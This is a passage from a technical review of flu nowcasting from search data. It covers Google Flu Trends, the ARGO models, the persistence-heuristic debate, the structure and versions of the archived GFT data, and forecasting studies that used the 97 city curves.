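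Here cᵢ and cᵢ′ are the search volumes (on the logit scale) for cluster i in the two weeks, σᵢ² sets how much the cluster can affect the estimate, and ℓᵢ sets how quickly similarity falls as the volumes diverge. A news story that raises searches for one phrase has a limited effect if searches for the other phrases in its cluster don't change.

Over five seasons from 2008 to 2013, the average percentage error was about 20% for a rebuilt GFT-type model, 12% for Elastic Net and 11% for the Gaussian process. Most of the gain therefore came from weighting queries individually. The curved relationships mattered more in the eight weeks around the 2012–13 peak, when they cut the error from 31.9% to 14.9%. Neither new model captured the height of the 2009 pandemic peak.

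Lampos and colleagues then fed the search-based estimate into a model that also used past ILI values, past errors and data from the same season in earlier years. The model was significantly more accurate with search data than with past values alone. Their paper came out in August 2015, two weeks before the closure, and is probably the technical account that Stefansen had promised. But its tests end in 2013, so it doesn't evaluate the model that Google ran in 2014–15.

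### ARGO

Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and S. C. Kou, statisticians and public health researchers in Boston and Cambridge, combined these ideas in 2015. Their model, ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), puts past ILI values and individual search terms into the same regression:

yₜ = μ + Σⱼ αⱼyₜ₋ⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢXᵢ,ₜ + error

where yₜ is the logit of the ILI percentage in week t, j runs over the previous 52 weeks, and Xᵢ,ₜ is the logarithm of the search volume for term i, with 100 terms in all. The coefficients α determine how much each past week counts, and the coefficients β do the same for each search term. A year of past values lets the model use both the current trend and the level at the same time last year.

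Yang, Santillana and Kou justify the equation by assuming that ILI depends on its own past, and that searches in any week depend only on that week's ILI. Under these assumptions, the best estimate is a linear combination of past ILI and current searches. A burst of flu news violates the second assumption, and ARGO deals with such changes by refitting often.

With the intercept, the equation has 153 coefficients, but Yang, Santillana and Kou fit it to only 104 weeks of data. They therefore add a penalty, as in Elastic Net, but keep only the part that can set coefficients to exactly zero. They minimise:

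Σₜ (yₜ − μ − Σⱼ αⱼyₜ₋ⱼ − Σᵢ βᵢXᵢ,ₜ)² + λ (Σⱼ |αⱼ| + Σᵢ |βᵢ|)

To see why this drops weak terms, suppose there is only one search term, scaled so that its squared values sum to 1, and ordinary least squares gives it the coefficient b. The penalised coefficient β then minimises (b − β)² + λ|β|. This moves b towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to exactly zero if its absolute value is smaller than that. With λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 0.50 becomes 0.40, while one of 0.08 becomes zero and the term drops out. A penalty on β² would shrink the same coefficients to 0.42 and 0.07 and keep both terms. In practice, ARGO kept an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week, compared with 38 for the model of Santillana and colleagues. Many terms add nothing once the regression includes past ILI.

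The weekly routine is as follows:

1. Take the latest 104 weeks for which CDC has published figures.
2. Fit the equation with the penalty, choosing λ by testing different values on held-out weeks.
3. Insert the past 52 ILI values and this week's search volumes, and convert the result back to a percentage.
4. When CDC publishes its next figure, add the new week, drop the oldest one and refit.

An outdated search habit drops out of the training data completely after two years. Yang, Santillana and Kou also changed the list of search terms once. They chose the first list using ILI data up to March 2009, and it included unrelated terms such as "march vacation" and "basketball standings", most of which got zero weight. The second list, chosen using data up to May 2010, consisted mostly of flu terms, because the newer data included flu outside the winter, which didn't coincide with the basketball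 season.

The next table compares the national RMSE of ARGO and five alternatives. Each RMSE is divided by that of the persistence baseline, which repeats last week's CDC figure, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the baseline's. AR(3) is an autoregression that estimates ILI from its values in the previous three weeks. GFT + AR(3) also uses GFT's estimate as an input.

| Model | March 2009 – July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
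|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GFT | 2.22 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 3.02 | 4.45 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| AR(3) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GFT + AR(3) | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Santillana and colleagues' method | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Persistence baseline (points) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

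ARGO had the smallest error in all five regular seasons. Only GFT + AR(3) did better during the pandemic, and its GFT input came from the 2009 model, which Google had trained on data from much of that period.

Yang, Santillana and Kou label the GFT row as the October 2014 version, but Google's file kept the estimates of earlier models for earlier seasons. GFT's error in 2012–13 was 4.45 times the baseline's 0.50 points, or 2.2 points, which matches the error that Santillana and colleagues had found for the published estimates. So only the 2014–15 column compares ARGO with Google's last model. That season, ARGO's RMSE was 0.20 points and GFT's was 0.33, even though ARGO had only public search data, which are much coarser than Google's logs.

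Yang, Santillana and Kou describe ARGO as twice as accurate as GFT + AR(3), based on a squared-error ratio of 2.17 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 4.53). ARGO's RMSE is about a third lower. ARGO also performed well when they repeated the test with CDC's unrevised figures, which answers a common objection to models of this kind.

#### How the weights move after an error

Past values pull an estimate towards what is normal for the season, so ARGO's estimate was too low when the pandemic began, in the week ending 2 May 2009. The following week's refit gave more weight to searches and less to past ILI, and the estimates recovered.

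Flu searches surged misleadingly in the winter of 2012–13, and ARGO, GFT and the method of Santillana and colleagues all missed the peak. Refitting then shifted ARGO's weight among the search terms and among the past values. According to Yang, Santillana and Kou, ARGO's peak came one week late, that of Santillana and colleagues two weeks late and GFT's about four weeks late. By the weekly figures from Google and CDC, GFT's peak was three weeks late. AR(3) also reacts late to sudden changes, because a rise or fall reaches it only through CDC's next figure.

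ARGO therefore shortens errors of this kind rather than preventing them, provided CDC's figures keep arriving and search behaviour does not change again in the meantime. Yang, Santillana and Kou acknowledge that an abrupt change to the search engine, or to how it displays health information, would still temporarily reduce accuracy.

### Regions and states

Smaller areas have fewer searches and fewer reporting clinics, so both the search data and the CDC figures are noisier. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019), in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, extended the method to the ten federal health regions. Their model, ARGO2, first uses search data to make a rough estimate for each region and for the nation. It then adjusts the regional estimates using the national one, the latest trend and how the regions' ILI figures usually move together.

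From March 2009 to March 2018, ARGO2's mean squared error was 36% below that of the persistence baseline. The severe 2017–18 season is the best test because Ning and colleagues had finalized their method in December 2016, before the season began. ARGO2's squared error that season was 58% below the baseline's.

Yang, Ning and Kou (2022), in *Use Internet Search Data to Accurately Track State-Level Influenza Epidemics*, added state-level estimates. Their model, ARGOX, covers 49 states, Washington DC and New York City. It uses data from other states where their epidemics are clearly related, and models a handful of states separately. From October 2014 to March 2020, its squared error was 28% below the baseline's, and it was the only method tested that did better than the baseline in all 51 places.

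All three models and GFT have results for 2014–15, so the loss of accuracy in smaller areas is easy to see. The table gives each one's mean squared error divided by the persistence baseline's.

| 2014–15 season | Nation | Ten regions | 51 states and cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO, ARGO2 or ARGOX | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GFT | 0.49 | 0.91 | 3.29 |

Google's last model was useful nationally and marginally useful for regions. For states, repeating CDC's last figure would have been far more accurate than Google's estimates, though CDC did not publish state figures at the time.

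### One data point

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, argue that simple rules often do better than complex models when conditions change quickly. They tested the persistence baseline, which repeats the last figure and which they call the recency heuristic, against GFT from March 2007 to August 2015. The mean absolute error was 0.20 points for the heuristic and 0.38 for GFT. The heuristic was also closer than GFT in most weeks in each of the ten regions.

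That comparison used CDC's final figures. With the first published ones, the heuristic still did better, with an error of 0.27 against 0.42 for GFT. But the heuristic depends on CDC's Friday release, while Google updated GFT daily. Anyone using the heuristic on a Wednesday would have had to repeat a CDC figure that was another week older.

Jennifer Castle, an economist at Oxford, accepts the result but argues in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021) that the heuristic does well because it adapts, not because it is simple. Suppose a series varies around an average of μ, which suddenly changes to μ*. A model that still uses μ will be wrong by about μ* − μ every week until someone updates it. The heuristic makes that error only once, because the next observation already reflects the new average. However, each of its estimates also carries over the previous week's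 random error, which doubles the variance of the forecast error.

The heuristic also underestimates flu levels whenever they are rising steadily. If ILI grows by 30% a week, last week's value is 23% too low. Castle concludes that complex models can perform well if they adapt too, and points to Doornik's finding that searches and calendar effects both help.

In their reply, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence*, tested a rule that allows for growth by adding part of the latest change:

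estimateₜ = ILIₜ₋₁ + a × (ILIₜ₋₁ − ILIₜ₋₂)

They tried a = 0.44, which fitted earlier data best, and a = 1, which assumes that the last change will repeat in full. Both lowered the mean absolute error only slightly.

Their case against GFT is sound, but it doesn't extend to search data in general, because they did not test a model that recalibrates. ARGO does recalibrate, and Yang, Santillana and Kou report that its error from 2009 to 2015 was 0.13 points, while the baseline had the same error of 0.20. These results fit Castle's emphasis on adaptability better than a preference for simplicity, since ARGO is much more complex than the heuristic and also more accurate.

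### How much searches add to CDC data

Most of ARGO's improvement on GFT came from using recent CDC figures. Between 2009 and 2015, GFT's national RMSE was 2.22 times that of a baseline that repeated last week's CDC figure, and ARGO's was 0.61 times. The baseline alone would have achieved about three-quarters of the reduction in error from GFT to ARGO. Searches can account for at most the remaining quarter, and ARGO's use of a year of past ILI values also contributed to it.

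For each comparison, the next table shows how much adding search data reduced the error of an estimate that already used CDC data.

| Comparison | Estimate without searches | Estimate with searches | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues, 2010–13 | Last CDC figure | Corrected GFT | 16% (RMSE) |
| Martin and colleagues, 2013–14 | Last CDC figure | Corrected GFT | 39% (RMSE) |
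| Preis and Moat, 2010–13 | Past ILI, 16-week window | Same, with GFT | 21% (MAE) |
| Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2009–15 | AR(3) | GFT + AR(3) | 5% (RMSE) |
| Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2009–15 | AR(3) | ARGO | 36% (RMSE) |
| Ning and colleagues, regions, 2009–18 | Last CDC figure | ARGO2 | 20% (RMSE) |
| Yang and colleagues, states, 2014–20 | Last CDC figure | ARGOX | 15% (RMSE) |

The figures for ARGO and its extensions are upper limits, because these models also use more past data or information from other places. The difference between 5% and 36% for the same years still suggests that how searches enter the model matters a great deal. Unlike GFT + AR(3), ARGO can drop a misleading query.

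Search data helps most when ILI is changing quickly. Yang, Santillana and Kou measured how well each model's week-to-week changes matched those in CDC's data. The correlation was 0.39 for AR(3), 0.71 for GFT and 0.76 for ARGO, although GFT's RMSE was more than three times ARGO's. Even in the years when GFT's estimates of the level of flu were badly wrong, they contained useful information about whether flu was rising or falling.

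## What the archived data contains, including the 97 city curves

Google kept its historical estimates available after it closed Flu Trends. Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group that republishes CDC's ILINet figures, keeps a fixed copy of the US data. According to Delphi's documentation, the copy runs weekly from week 40 of 2003 to week 32 of 2015. The first week began on 28 September and the last on 9 August, for a total of 620 weeks.

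| Level | Series |
|---|---|
| Nation | 1 |
| Federal health regions | 10 |
| States and the District of Columbia | 51 |
| Cities | 97 |
| Total | 159 |

The city curves would hold 60,140 values if none were missing, but many of the series in Google's files start late.

### What a value means

Delphi's example is the national value for the first week of 2015, which is 4647. The documentation doesn't state the unit. *Novel specification tests for additive concurrent model formulation* (2022), a statistics paper that uses GFT data, gives the unit as ILI cases per 100,000 doctor visits. Dividing by 1,000 converts the value to a percentage of visits, the measure CDC uses, so Google estimated that 4.647% of visits that week were for ILI. CDC's figure was 4.21%. Because the value is a rate, 4647 means the same share of visits in a small city as in a large one.

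The curves are the output of Google's model, not search volumes or observations of flu, although the help page for Delphi's R software is titled *Google Flu Trends flu search volume*.

The distinction between illness and searching matters when researchers relate the curves to other variables. *Novel specification tests* uses the 2013–14 values as its measure of flu activity and explains them partly by the gap between a day's highest and lowest temperatures. Changeable weather might make people ill, but it might also make healthy people search more, and researchers can't separate the two effects using GFT's values alone.

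### How to get the data

Anyone can request the data from Delphi without a password by specifying the places and weeks, with the first week of 2015 written as 201501. Delphi's current R and Python packages both have a function for this, pub_gft. A newer version of the documentation refers users to a list of the cities and gives the licence as Google's Terms of Service. University of Toronto Libraries' *Google flu trends (archived data)*, a catalogue entry for Google's own files, also lists access as open.

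Google's files label each week by the date of its Sunday, while Delphi uses CDC's week numbers. By CDC's numbering, 2003, 2008 and 2014 had 53 weeks, so the value 52 rows earlier does not always come from the same week of the year.

### Why papers report different numbers of cities

GFT launched without city estimates. *Google Flu Trends in 121 U.S. cities* (Mohebbi, 2010) announced them on 12 January 2010, a few months after the second pandemic wave had peaked.

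Researchers who used the data soon afterwards counted 122 cities. *Bayesian Nonparametric Covariance Regression* (Fox and Dunson, 2011) lists 183 series: one national, 50 states, 10 regions and 122 cities. That list omits the District of Columbia, although the paper's analysis of the states includes it. If the District counts as a state, as it does in Delphi's copy, the 183 series are one national, 51 states, 10 regions and 121 cities, which matches Google's number of cities. *Sparse Vector Autoregressive Modeling* (Davis, Zang and Zheng, 2012) lists both the District and 122 cities, so it may count Washington twice.

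Delphi's copy has 24 fewer cities than Google launched with, and the documentation does not explain why. Klembczyk, Jalalpour and colleagues downloaded city data in June 2014, and their paper, *Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits*, still refers to 122 metropolitan areas. If that number was up to date, Google may have dropped the missing cities in GFT's last 14 months, perhaps when it changed models that autumn.

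Studies of the worldwide data have even more series to use, as a download that combines all the countries can contain over 300. By 2014 GFT covered 29 countries, according to Stefansen, and some had regional series. For a case study, the Statistical Society of Canada provided GFT data for Canada and nine of its ten provinces, covering the same weeks as Delphi's US data.

### Missing early values

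In the file that Fox and Dunson used, only 114 of the 183 series had values in September 2003. The number rose to 130 after one year, 173 after two, 178 after three and all 183 after five. The missing values fall in unbroken blocks of weeks. Some states have gaps too. South Dakota, for example, lacked values for 58 of the 157 weeks that Fox and Dunson examined from five flu seasons between 2004 and 2010. Small places probably had too few flu searches in the early years for Google to make an estimate.

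If software wrongly reads these blanks as zeros, the curve appears to jump from no flu to its normal level in a single week. The gaps also mean that many series lack the early, intense season of 2003–04.

### Which model produced which weeks

Only some of the estimates in the archive are the ones Google published at the time. GFT went through four models, and when Google introduced the second in September 2009, it replaced all the earlier estimates with back-dated ones, as Olson and colleagues describe.

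After that, Google mostly left its past estimates unchanged. According to *Twitter improves influenza forecasting*, the main US file had the 2013 model's estimates only from August 2013, and Google published that model's estimates for earlier dates separately. In June 2014, Klembczyk and colleagues downloaded the city estimates for 2005–2011, which they attribute to the 2009 model. The 2014 model's estimates did not replace those for older seasons either, since the huge error of 2012–13 was still in the data that Yang, Santillana and Kou used in 2015.

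The history of the US file is therefore probably as follows.

| Weeks | Model | When Google made the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 – September 2009 | 2009 | Afterwards |
| September 2009 – July 2013 | 2009 | At the time |
| August 2013 – autumn 2014 | 2013 | At the time, except for the first weeks |
| Autumn 2014 – August 2015 | 2014, with CDC data | At the time |

The exception in the third row arises because Google applied the 2013 model retroactively from 1 August, after it had already published the old model's estimates for some of those weeks. Lazer and colleagues downloaded the data in September 2013 and March 2014, and found lower values in the second download for the six overlapping weeks. The exact week when Google switched to the 2014 model is unclear.

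Delphi's documentation does not mention model versions, but a copy can be checked against a few known values. For the week of 20 September 2009, Lazer and colleagues found an estimate of 4.254% on Google's main download page, almost three times the 1.458% in the mislabelled file that held the 2008 model's estimates. A copy with the history in the table should have 4254 for week 38 of 2009, about 10,560 for week 3 of 2013 and 1405 for week 41 of 2013.

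Papers that use the data don't always describe it correctly. Fox and Dunson attribute their data to the original 45-query model, as do Davis, Zang and Zheng. But both datasets run to late 2010, so they must come from the 2009 model, which used about 160 queries. Fox and Dunson also count it as an advantage that Google did not revise its estimates. That was true from week to week, but Google had revised six years of past estimates the year before.

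Google calculated an even larger part of the city curves retrospectively. It published no city estimates before January 2010, so it filled in the first 328 of the 620 weeks later, including both waves of the pandemic. The 2009 model was already in place for most of the second wave, so the estimates for those weeks come from a model that Google had not fitted to them.

### How accurate the local estimates are

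Mohebbi called the city estimates "experimental", meaning that Google had not validated them against official data. Mohebbi also said that Google made them in a similar way to the national estimates, but Google never published the details. In *Subregional Nowcasts of Seasonal Influenza Using Search Trends*, Kandula, Hsu and Shaman (2017) think Google probably applied its regional models to local searches, because it had no CDC data to fit models for smaller areas.

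If so, differences in search habits would shift a whole curve up or down. In the invented example used earlier, doubling the query fraction raised the estimate from 2.7% to 4.9%. Two cities with the same amount of illness could differ by that much if people in one searched twice as often, so comparing the heights of two cities' curves is risky.

Kandula and colleagues could test the state estimates because CDC gave them unpublished ILI figures for all 50 states. They compared the estimates with these figures for each state in each of the six seasons from 2005–06 to 2010–11. The median correlation was 0.89, and the median RMSE was 0.93 percentage points. The table shows these medians by state size.

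| State population | States | Correlation | RMSE (points) | Average error, % of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 million | 14 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 76 |
| 2 to 5 million | 14 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 77 |
| 5 to 7.5 million | 10 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 68 |
| Over 7.5 million | 12 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 70 |

The percentage errors are large partly because, in weeks with very little flu, even a small miss is a large percentage. But states with larger populations have better correlations and hardly any better RMSE, which suggests that many of the state curves had the right shape but the wrong level.

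Random forest models built by Kandula and colleagues also support this reading. They trained some of the models on each state's ILI figures, which Google could not do. The best of these had a lower median correlation than GFT (0.80 against 0.89) but also a lower RMSE (0.84 against 0.93 points). They attribute the smaller errors to the training, which corrected for the usual difference between a state's ILI level and its region's. When they trained models on regional figures and applied them to states, as Google probably did, GFT had the higher correlation and about the same RMSE.

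Google produced GFT's estimates for the first four of these seasons retrospectively, using a model fitted to regional data from the same years. This does not seem to have inflated the correlations much, because the medians for the two later seasons were 0.97 and 0.89. A bigger limitation is that the comparison ends in 2011, just before GFT's long run of overestimates began.

The broadest check of GFT's city estimates is by Klembczyk and colleagues, who compared them with emergency department visits for influenza or pneumonia in 19 cities from 2005 to 2011. Correlations ranged from 0.67 in Newark to 0.93 in Knoxville, with a median of 0.84. The median was lowest in the 2009 season, at 0.78. Because the study compared a percentage of visits with a number of visits, the correlations show only how closely the shapes of the curves match.

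They also looked for city features that might explain the differences. Five of the 15 features they tested were associated with the correlation at p < 0.10, including lower socioeconomic status and more emergency visits per person. Chance alone would produce one or two such associations in 15 tests, and the analysis had only 18 cities after they excluded Newark as an outlier.

Olson and colleagues' data for New York City show how wrong the level of a city curve could be. The back-dated curve peaks at 3.1% in spring 2009, less than a quarter of the official peak. In 2012–13 it reaches more than double the official peak, so no single correction factor would fix both errors.

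### Why the curves are nonstationary

The average level of every curve changes with the seasons, but not on a fixed schedule. Based on the comparison by Olson and colleagues, the archived national curve peaked in Christmas week in 2003, in mid-February in 2005, 2009 and 2011, and in early March in 2012. The pandemic season peaked in October 2009, and the next very large peak came in mid-January 2013. In 2005–06 and 2006–07, the curve had two peaks each season, one at the end of December and one in February or early March. A forecasting method that repeats last year's curve can therefore get the timing of the peak wrong by months.

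The 2009 pandemic added a wave in the spring, when flu is normally declining. The archived national curve reaches 2.1% that spring, compared with the 1.5% that GFT showed at the time.

Much of the 2012–13 spike came from a change in how people searched rather than from flu. Anyone who forecasts the curves still has to predict it, even though a method that perfectly predicted actual influenza-like illness (ILI) would miss most of it.

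Changes of model can also produce breaks. The 2013 model's estimates were about 12% below the old model's in the weeks that overlapped, so a 2% estimate would become about 1.75% without any change in illness or searching. The 2014 model used recent CDC figures, which may have changed how each week's value depends on earlier ones. Nobody has published the size of these breaks for the city curves.

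Fox and Dunson found that the correlations between states' curves also varied over time. Even so, the 97 city curves are far from independent, because the cities share national epidemics and national news, and Google probably used much the same equation for all of them.

### Data that is easily confused with GFT

Several other datasets have similar names or similar uses.

| Dataset | What a value represents |
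|---|---|
| GFT archive | Google's estimate of ILI per 100,000 doctor visits |
| Google Trends | Relative search volume for a chosen term |
| Google Health Trends (Delphi) | Relative search volume for a query or topic |
| ILINet | Percentage of visits that providers report as ILI |
| "ILI" benchmark | CDC's national ILI data, repackaged for machine learning |

Google Trends gives a separate series for each search term, and its users have to decide which terms to combine and how. In GFT, Google had already made those choices. Delphi's *Google Health Trends* describes another set of search data, which covers queries such as "how to get over the flu" and requires a password to access.

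Kandula and colleagues used Google's Extended Trends, a similar data source for researchers. It gives the probability that people search for a term during a search session, calculated from a random sample of 10% to 15% of all searches. Google reports the probability as zero if too few people searched for the term. This often happens in individual states even for terms that are common nationally, so these series are much patchier than GFT's.

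The "ILI" dataset causes a different confusion, because machine learning papers often describe it simply as influenza data. Its series come from doctors' reports, whereas the GFT city curves come from Google's model, so errors on the two are not comparable. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) take the dataset from a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues and use it in *TFB*, a benchmark for comparing forecasting methods. In their tests on it, the neural network PatchTST had an error of 0.835, and vector autoregression, a much older statistical method, had an error of 1.012.

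## Testing time series models on the curves

Statisticians began using GFT's output as test data while the service was still running. A free file contained well over a hundred weekly series that rose together each winter but differed in height and timing. Davis, Zang and Zheng valued its geographic detail, which CDC's public figures lacked. The data was difficult to model. Fox and Dunson point out that GARCH models, a standard way to model changing variance, can't deal with missing values and rarely cover more than five series. The 2009 pandemic and the spike of 2012–13 added breaks to the curves.

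*A Unified Framework for Long Range and Cold Start Forecasting* (Xie, Tank and colleagues, 2018) used the GFT data to forecast a full year at a time for regions around the world. *Some models are useful, but when?* (Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the 2024 study with a similar title, used GFT's known failure to test a rule for deciding when to refit a model.

| Study | GFT series | Task | Forecast score on GFT data |
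|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and Dunson | 183 US series | Describe how correlations change | No |
| Davis, Zang and Zheng | 46 US states | Forecast 1 to 4 weeks ahead | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | 311 regions worldwide | Forecast a year, fill gaps | Yes |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 10 US health regions | Decide when to refit | No |

None of the four gives a forecast score for the 97 city curves, so a new result on those curves can't be compared directly with theirs. A paper that tests a model on "97 regions" of US GFT data most likely means the cities, because the other levels of Delphi's archive have 1, 10 and 51 series. Checking the series names would settle this, since a researcher could also get 97 series by dropping incomplete ones from a larger file.

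### Correlations that change from week to week

If Boston's curve is unusually high this week, New York's may be too. How much one can infer depends on how closely the two cities move together, and Fox and Dunson let this vary over time. For 183 series, a single week's covariance matrix contains 183 variances and 16,653 covariances. They had 370 weeks of data, with at most one value per series per week, so they couldn't estimate each week's matrix separately. They built all the matrices from a much smaller set of parts instead:

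Σ(t) = Θ ξ(t) ξ(t)′ Θ′ + Σ₀

Here Σ(t) is the covariance matrix in week t, ξ(t) contains 200 curves that change smoothly over time, and Θ contains fixed weights that link these curves to the 183 series. The Σ₀ term adds noise specific to each series. Because every series depends on the same curves, the model can use data from the other series when one has gaps.

The results show regions becoming more correlated during flu seasons. The correlations were mostly local in February 2006, during a mild season, and stronger in February 2008, when flu was more severe. New York and California were often highly correlated despite the distance. Fox and Dunson attribute this to similar populations and heavy travel between the two states, but national news could have the same effect on search data. The model also used the other series to infer a plausible pattern for South Dakota in February 2006, nine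 months before the state's data begins.

Fox and Dunson tested predictions only on simulated data. They removed 48 of 1,000 values and measured how far each model's predicted distribution for the missing values was from the true one, where zero is a perfect match. Their model scored 0.12, compared with 0.29 for a version with a constant covariance. The simulated data had a changing covariance, which favours their model. On the GFT data, the model estimates each week's correlations from the weeks before and after it. That works for describing past epidemics, but a forecaster doesn't yet have data from the weeks after.

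### Forecasting one state from the others

Davis, Zang and Zheng did forecast GFT's curves. They used a vector autoregression, which predicts each state's value from the values in all states over the previous weeks. With two weeks of history, the model is

yₜ = A₁yₜ₋₁ + A₂yₜ₋₂ + error

where yₜ lists the values for 46 states and A₁ and A₂ are 46 × 46 tables of coefficients. That makes 4,232 coefficients, or 92 for each state, and the training data covers only 260 weeks, from January 2006 to December 2010. With so many coefficients, the model fits a lot of noise.

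Davis, Zang and Zheng therefore set most of the coefficients to zero, in two steps. They first ranked all 1,035 pairs of states by how strongly the two series move together once the influence of the other states is removed, and kept the top 290 pairs. From the coefficients that remained, they kept those that were large relative to their standard errors. To decide where to stop in each step, they minimised the Bayesian information criterion,

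BIC = −2 log L + m log T

where L is the likelihood of the data under the model, m the number of coefficients and T the number of weeks. With 260 weeks, log T is about 5.6, so an extra coefficient has to raise log L by at least 2.8 to be worth keeping. The final model had 763 coefficients.

They compared it with the full model and with a Lasso version on 24 weeks from July to December 2011. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points of doctor visits.

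| Model | Coefficients | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step sparse model | 763 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Lasso | 3,123 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Full model | 4,232 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Removing four-fifths of the coefficients lowered the error by 6% one week ahead and by 25% four weeks ahead. The advantage over Lasso was smaller, between 3% and 7%.

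The score of 0.32 points is hard to judge, because all three models are vector autoregressions and the study has no persistence baseline, which would simply repeat the last value. The test period is also an easy one for such a baseline, because it runs from midsummer to Christmas and GFT's national curve did not peak that season until early March.

Most of the period also falls within GFT's long run of overestimating flu, so an accurate forecast of the curves that autumn would have included much of that error.

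The remaining coefficients form some geographic patterns. The six New England states help predict one another, and values in Colorado, Montana and Utah help predict those in Texas and its neighbours a week or two later. These patterns may partly reflect how flu spreads, but they are weak evidence about routes of infection because the data measures searches.

### Forecasting a whole year at once

Xie and colleagues tried to forecast all 52 weeks of a year in one go. They cut each region's history into separate years and treated each year as a column of 52 numbers, which gave 3,197 columns for 311 regions. They also removed trends and put the series on a common scale, because they wanted to predict the usual seasonal shape and not the trend from one year to the next. Their model for one region in one year is

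y = f(φ) + Lr + b + error

where y is the column of 52 values and φ describes the region, using the words in the summary of its Wikipedia article. The function f turns that description into a seasonal curve. L contains a few curves shared by all regions, r sets how much each contributes in this region and year, and b is an intercept for each week. Words that place a region in Australia, for instance, could move its peak to the southern winter.

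The descriptions used 3,356 word features, so a model with a separate coefficient for every feature and week would have had about 175,000 of them. In the simplest version, Xie and colleagues first compressed the features into a few numbers. Other versions used smooth curves or a neural network.

They set four tasks:

- forecast the final year of each series from its earlier years;
- forecast a year for a region with no history at all;
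- do the same when the first eight weeks are known;
- fill in blocks of missing values within a series.

The table gives the mean squared error for each task. If the test year is typical, always predicting a series' average would give an error of about 1.

| Method | Final year | No history | First 8 weeks known | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past years | 0.583 | – | – | – |
| Average of regions with similar articles | – | 0.592 | 0.512 | – |
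| Autoregression | 1.29 | – | – | – |
| TRMF | 1.15 | – | – | 0.220 |
| Article text only | 0.559 | 0.511 | 0.467 | 0.472 |
| Text and shared curves | 0.560 | 0.521 | 0.452 | 0.358 |
| Same, with smooth curves | 0.582 | 0.520 | 0.424 | 0.372 |
| Same, with a neural network | 0.561 | 0.503 | 0.429 | 0.415 |

TRMF (temporal regularized matrix factorization) reduces the series to a few shared curves and forecasts those step by step. TRMF and autoregression both did badly on the final year because they use each week's forecast to make the next one, so errors build up over 52 steps. Averaging past years gave half the error of either method. The best new model improved on that average by only 4% (8% by mean absolute error). If Xie and colleagues had compared their models only with the two step-by-step methods, the improvement would have looked like more than 50%.

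The gains are larger for regions without a history, up to 15% over the average of similar regions. When eight weeks of data are known, the gains reach 17%, although only the version with smooth curves beat that average by mean absolute error.

For the final-year task, the model uses only the description of the region. It has no data to estimate r for the coming year, so it omits that term, and a region gets the same forecast whether the season is mild or severe. This is reasonable for planning around a typical winter, but it would not have helped anyone anticipate the pandemic or the spike of 2012–13.

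### When should Google have refitted the model?

Hoffman and colleagues consider three ways to handle an ageing model: keeping it unchanged, recalibrating its output with a small sample of new data, or refitting it from scratch. Refitting takes the most resources but removes the drift. Recalibrating takes fewer, but nobody knows in advance how well it will work, because that depends on how far the model has drifted.

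They borrow a formula from investment theory to weigh the options:

U = −E(MSE) − (λ/2) × risk − (θ/2) × ambiguity

E(MSE) is the expected squared error of whatever the user wants to estimate. Risk is the variance in that error due to sampling, and ambiguity is the variance due to uncertainty about the drift. λ and θ measure how much the user dislikes each. The rule finds the split of a budget between refitting and recalibrating that maximizes U, then picks the option with the larger share. It keeps the old model only if refitting and recalibrating are both expected to do worse.

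For GFT, Hoffman and colleagues wanted to estimate the coefficient for Region 2 (New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands) in a regression of ILI on region. This in effect compares average ILI levels and gives little information about peaks. Google never published its costs, so they chose their own: a total budget of 200, with 10 for refitting, 1 for each Google estimate and 2 for each estimate paired with a CDC figure. They projected the error of each option from a calibration period before each decision and tried a range of values for λ and θ.

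| Decision for | Calibration period | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | January 2006 – June 2008 | Recalibrate, for almost all values |
| 2009 | January 2006 – June 2009 | About evenly divided |
| 2011 | January 2008 – June 2011 | Refit, for almost all values |

Hoffman and colleagues say the 2008 result favours keeping the model, but their plot compares recalibrating with refitting. They conclude that Google should have refitted the model sometime in 2008–2009, and definitely before 2011. They add that this decision followed from applying their rule to information available at the time.

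The results for 2008 and 2009 can't show Google's original model going out of date. The estimates came from Delphi's copy, where the values before September 2009 are almost certainly the back-dated output of the second model. Nobody had those values in June 2008 or June 2009, and Google had fitted the second model to data from the same years. The 2011 result is more credible because about half of its calibration period consists of estimates that Google published at the time. It also came just before the long run of overestimates began.

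Hoffman and colleagues say that Google never refitted the model after 2009, but Google released new versions in 2013 and 2014. Both came after the last of the three decisions, so the mistake does not affect the results.

They checked the rule more directly on electricity data from New South Wales, where a merger of power grids had changed how prices and demand were related. The rule selected refitting, which gave the most accurate estimate of a data centre's monthly bill. The estimate was off by about $0.4 million on a bill of $33.3 million, compared with $0.8 million for recalibrating and $1.3 million for retaining. They report no such check for GFT, and outsiders could not have refitted Google's model without its search logs. The closest evidence is Google's retraining trial, which covered only the worst weeks of 2012–13.

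### A fair test on the 97 city curves

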